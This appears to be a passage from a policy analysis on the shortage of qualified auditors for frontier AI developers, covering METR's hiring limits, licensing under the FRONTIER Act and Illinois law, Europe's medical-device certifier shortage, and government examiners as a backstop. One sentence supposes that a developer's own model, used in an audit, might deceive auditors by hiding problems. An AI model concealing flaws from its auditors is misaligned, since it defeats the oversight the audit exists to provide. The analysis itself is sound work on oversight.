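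The same experts also advise governments. METR is partnering with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives the European AI Office technical help. If a government counts on its own institute to fill gaps in the private market, that institute may rely on the same people.

### Why the supply grows slowly

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like the team to be many times larger and could raise the funds, but could not find enough researchers. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

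Most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Many experts at these companies also own shares in their employers, so changing jobs could mean giving up wealth as well as pay.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot examine a job that none of them understands. This would favor large teams, or partnerships between small ones, since a group that knows biology well may have nobody who can judge how a company secures its servers.

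New graduates can't fill the gap quickly. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It reports that AI safety organizations turn away promising junior researchers because they lack senior ones to supervise them. AI tools have made this worse by raising the standard a new recruit must meet to be useful.

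Expertise in auditing and in AI models is also mostly found in different organizations. Illinois requires an auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience with people who understand frontier safety. James and Chase Malackowski argue in The Korea Times that accounting firms meet the first requirement better than the second, and that the reverse is true of evaluation groups. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a new profession of AI auditors, but the work each kind of organization does today supports their point. An accounting firm knows how to collect evidence that a client followed its own rules and keep it in a form another auditor can check, but it may not know whether a test of a model's biological knowledge is any good.

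They also think that evaluation groups' research ties with developers could disqualify them from auditing in Illinois. That depends on whether the law counts free computing or a joint project as a financial interest. If it does, it will exclude many of the people who know the models best.

Firms that audit ordinary software companies could enter the market too. One commercial auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), wants rules for the Accord's auditors partly to protect careful firms from competitors that undercut them. Weak licensing can reduce the supply of good auditors, as strict licensing can, because a firm has less reason to spend years training AI specialists if developers can hire a cheap firm that does little.

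### Models change faster than the tests

Auditors also have to keep inventing new tests. METR, in its study of Anthropic, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Their update has 11 contributors, equal to nearly a third of METR's August staff, even though it covers only public models.

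Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO loses its license if new technology makes its methods obsolete. A small IVO might have to choose between finishing this year's audits and developing the tests it will need to keep its license next year.

Auditing companies at regular intervals would take less work than assessing each model when it goes on sale, and METR considers it more promising for detecting misaligned models. If a developer releases five models a year, an auditor that examines the whole company every six months writes two reports instead of five. It can also cover models that the developer never releases. But the auditor still has to watch for important changes between reports.

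AI agents could do some of the audit work. METR found that agents can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary. Agents could therefore build and run many tests while people decide what to test and what the results mean. An auditor should be careful about using a developer's model to examine that developer, because a deceptive model might also hide problems in the audit.

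### How Europe ran short of medical-device certifiers

The European Union's medical device rules show how stricter licensing can cause a shortage. Before a manufacturer can sell a pacemaker or hip implant in the EU, it must choose and pay a certifier, called a notified body, to approve the device. A French company, PIP, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone even though a German certifier had approved its quality system. The scandal helped persuade the EU to pass a stricter law in 2017.

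The law made certifiers reapply for approval and meet tougher tests of expertise and independence. It also required manufacturers to get new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years. Demand for certifiers therefore rose just as many of them lost the right to work under the new rules.

More than 50 certifiers worked under the old rules. Authorities had approved only about 20 under the new law when it took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The European Commission reported in January 2023 that certifiers had received about 8,100 applications and issued just under 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, but certifiers expected to issue only about 7,000 new ones by then. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months.

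Hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years. In March 2023 the EU therefore postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. About 50 certifiers had approval by 2025, so the shortage was partly temporary.

Strict licensing was only one cause. Many manufacturers also applied late or sent incomplete files, and the pandemic made site visits difficult. The EU might have avoided much of the trouble by approving enough certifiers before it made the old certificates expire. Repeated postponements reward manufacturers that wait and penalize those that paid to comply early.

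### What would be different for AI

Frontier AI has a handful of developers, whereas Europe has thousands of device manufacturers, so adding two or three audit teams, or losing one, could make a large difference. Device certifiers also had decades of experience and published technical standards, while officials licensing AI auditors would still be working out what a competent audit is.

A shortage of AI auditors would also hurt different people than the shortage in medical devices did. A device manufacturer could not sell its product without a certificate, so the delay affected patients and hospitals. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could keep training and selling its models while it waited for the first IVO, and might be happy to wait. The public would bear the risk of models that nobody had assessed.

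Illinois does not require auditors to be licensed, so developers would probably find someone to sign a report in 2028 even if qualified auditors were scarce. The shortage would then lead to shallow audits instead of a queue. Those audits might not disclose their limits, whereas the auditors of English councils said when they could not form an opinion.

A shortage of qualified auditors can help independence in one way. If every good auditor is fully booked, a developer that dislikes a harsh report cannot switch to another good one, so r, the risk of losing the client, falls. But the developer could still switch to a worse auditor unless licensing keeps that auditor out. A small pool would also make it easier to predict which auditor a lottery would pick.

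### Should the state do the audits itself?

If private auditors are scarce, government staff could do more of the work. Stein and colleagues used their nine case studies, which range from aircraft and radio devices to cybersecurity at nuclear plants, to propose three steps for dividing the work in AI:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, given the possible harm, the uncertainty, the secrecy and the cost of checking. A critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
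2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits that need few secrets favors private firms.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that best fits the answers.

The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or concern critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private firms could audit a developer's governance and security, and run standard tests through the interface that customers use. The FRONTIER Act instead has private IVOs decide whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. ARI's plan is closer to the paper's advice because it keeps that judgment with the government.

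The paper estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of public audit staff if AI remains risky and a few companies dominate it. To get this figure, it took the staff that American public bodies use in other fields and scaled the numbers to an AI industry worth $25 billion:

| Field | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
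| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues call these rough first approximations, and the method has clear problems. The estimate based on aviation would rise to between 1,200 and 1,800 people if AI revenue doubled, even if the same seven companies earned all of it. The nuclear estimate multiplies a team of 40 by at least 30. The accounting figure looks too low for a field in which the PCAOB inspected 930 audits in 2024, though the figure may count only some of the staff.

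Counting teams, which gives an estimate of 30 to 120 people, seems a better guide to the staff needed for the work the FRONTIER Act requires. But a public body would also have to develop tests, supervise private auditors and prepare for emergencies, so a total in the low hundreds is plausible. The mix of skills matters too. Where public bodies examine complex products themselves, as in aviation and medical devices, 70 to 90 percent of their audit staff are technical specialists.

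Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to this size, with more than 100 technical staff, though only some of them are available for testing. It receives £66 million a year, far more than its American counterpart, CAISI, has had. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, enough for about 40 people at $250,000 each a year. The June draft of the federal bill would have given CAISI ten times as much.

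Neither institute can force a developer to give it access. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway notes that CAISI concentrates on security risks and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Both institutes therefore work mainly as expert testers. They lack the powers of the regulators that Stein and colleagues studied, and CAISI also lacks their funding.

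### When should the duty to hire an auditor begin?

The July U.S. House of Representatives bill is designed to avoid Europe's mistake. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so the one-year period doesn't begin if no qualified IVO exists.

But a single IVO with room for one client is enough to start the one-year period. Suppose there are six very large developers. A year later all six must have an IVO, and the five that failed to find one could each face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary would then be under pressure to license weak applicants, or the only IVO might take on more clients than it could examine properly.

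It would be safer to start the compliance period once licensed IVOs together have the capacity to audit every covered developer. The government could also phase in the duty, beginning with the developers whose models pose the greatest danger. Waiting wouldn't make auditors less independent, but it would give developers a reason to limit auditing capacity, for instance by hiring auditors' staff. The law could set a final date after which government examiners would assess any developer without an IVO.

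The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on IVOs would also cover how many exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out. This would not reduce IVOs' independence, since the office answers to Congress and does not hire or license them. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, but the licensing rules alone could take 180 days, so it might describe a market only a few months old. Reports every six months would be more useful at the start.

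### Letting new auditors in

A provisional license would let a new auditor work under limits while it gained experience. The license might last two years and cover only one kind of risk. The July bill has no such license, and one would be hard to reconcile with its requirement that every part of an applicant's plan be adequate.

A new auditor could be especially reluctant to offend clients, whom it would need to prove itself, or officials, whose approval it would need for a full license. An agency could reduce the pressure from clients by starting new auditors on back-checks, which the agency would assign and pay for. It could then compare their findings with an experienced auditor's before letting developers hire them.

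Subcontracting, which the bill allows, is the quickest way to combine knowledge of auditing with knowledge of AI. An accounting firm could manage the evidence and sign the report while specialists tested the model. But several IVOs may depend on the same specialist and so miss the same weaknesses. If two auditors each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing a weakness, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If both hire the same biology group, which uses the same tests, the chance that both miss it could stay close to 20 percent. A back-check should therefore use different subcontractors as well as a different IVO.

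### Grants and shared facilities

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund new ones and assign them to developers. Industry fees would fund it, but companies would choose whether to take part, so a developer that disliked a report could stop paying, which would threaten the whole pool of auditors. A compulsory levy would protect the auditors better than voluntary fees.

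Developers may also hire away auditors whose training was funded by government grants. Suppose the government trains 20 auditors at a cost of $300,000 each, and half join developers within two years. The government will have spent $600,000 for each auditor who remains. It could require trainees to repay part of the grant if they leave early, although this might deter the best applicants. Training should also include time with experienced auditors, because the field is short of supervisors as well as recruits.

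Shared facilities would save each new auditor from building its own. A public body could run secure offices with enough computing power to test models, and developers could bring copies of their systems there. This would keep developers from watching the auditors' tests, but it would also put several companies' secrets in one place, making the site a valuable target for thieves. California could let auditors use CalCompute, so that the proposed surcharge on audit fees would at least help pay for audits.

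Auditors can share software more easily. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. Shared software lets a small group start work sooner. It does little harm to auditors' independence from developers, but a fault could mislead everyone who uses it, so back-checks should sometimes use different tools.

### Government examiners as a backstop

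Government examiners could fill the gap when no private auditor is available. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI to become the government's "premier institution" for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers may prefer one federal examiner to several private ones, but a permanent public team would also make it easier to deny licenses to weak auditors.

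The government would have to hire from the same small pool. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, less than half of METR's top offer. If CAISI recruited 50 frontier specialists, many might come from METR, Apollo and similar groups, and the total supply would hardly grow. Congress could allow higher pay for a few posts, and CAISI could concentrate on recruiting from developers, national laboratories and cybersecurity firms.

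A government backstop would make audits less dependent on developers' fees but more exposed to political pressure. A sensible compromise is to use government examiners first where the danger is greatest or no private auditor is available, and to publish the reasons for each assignment. As more private auditors qualify, the government could do fewer full audits and use its staff for back-checks, which would keep their skills current.
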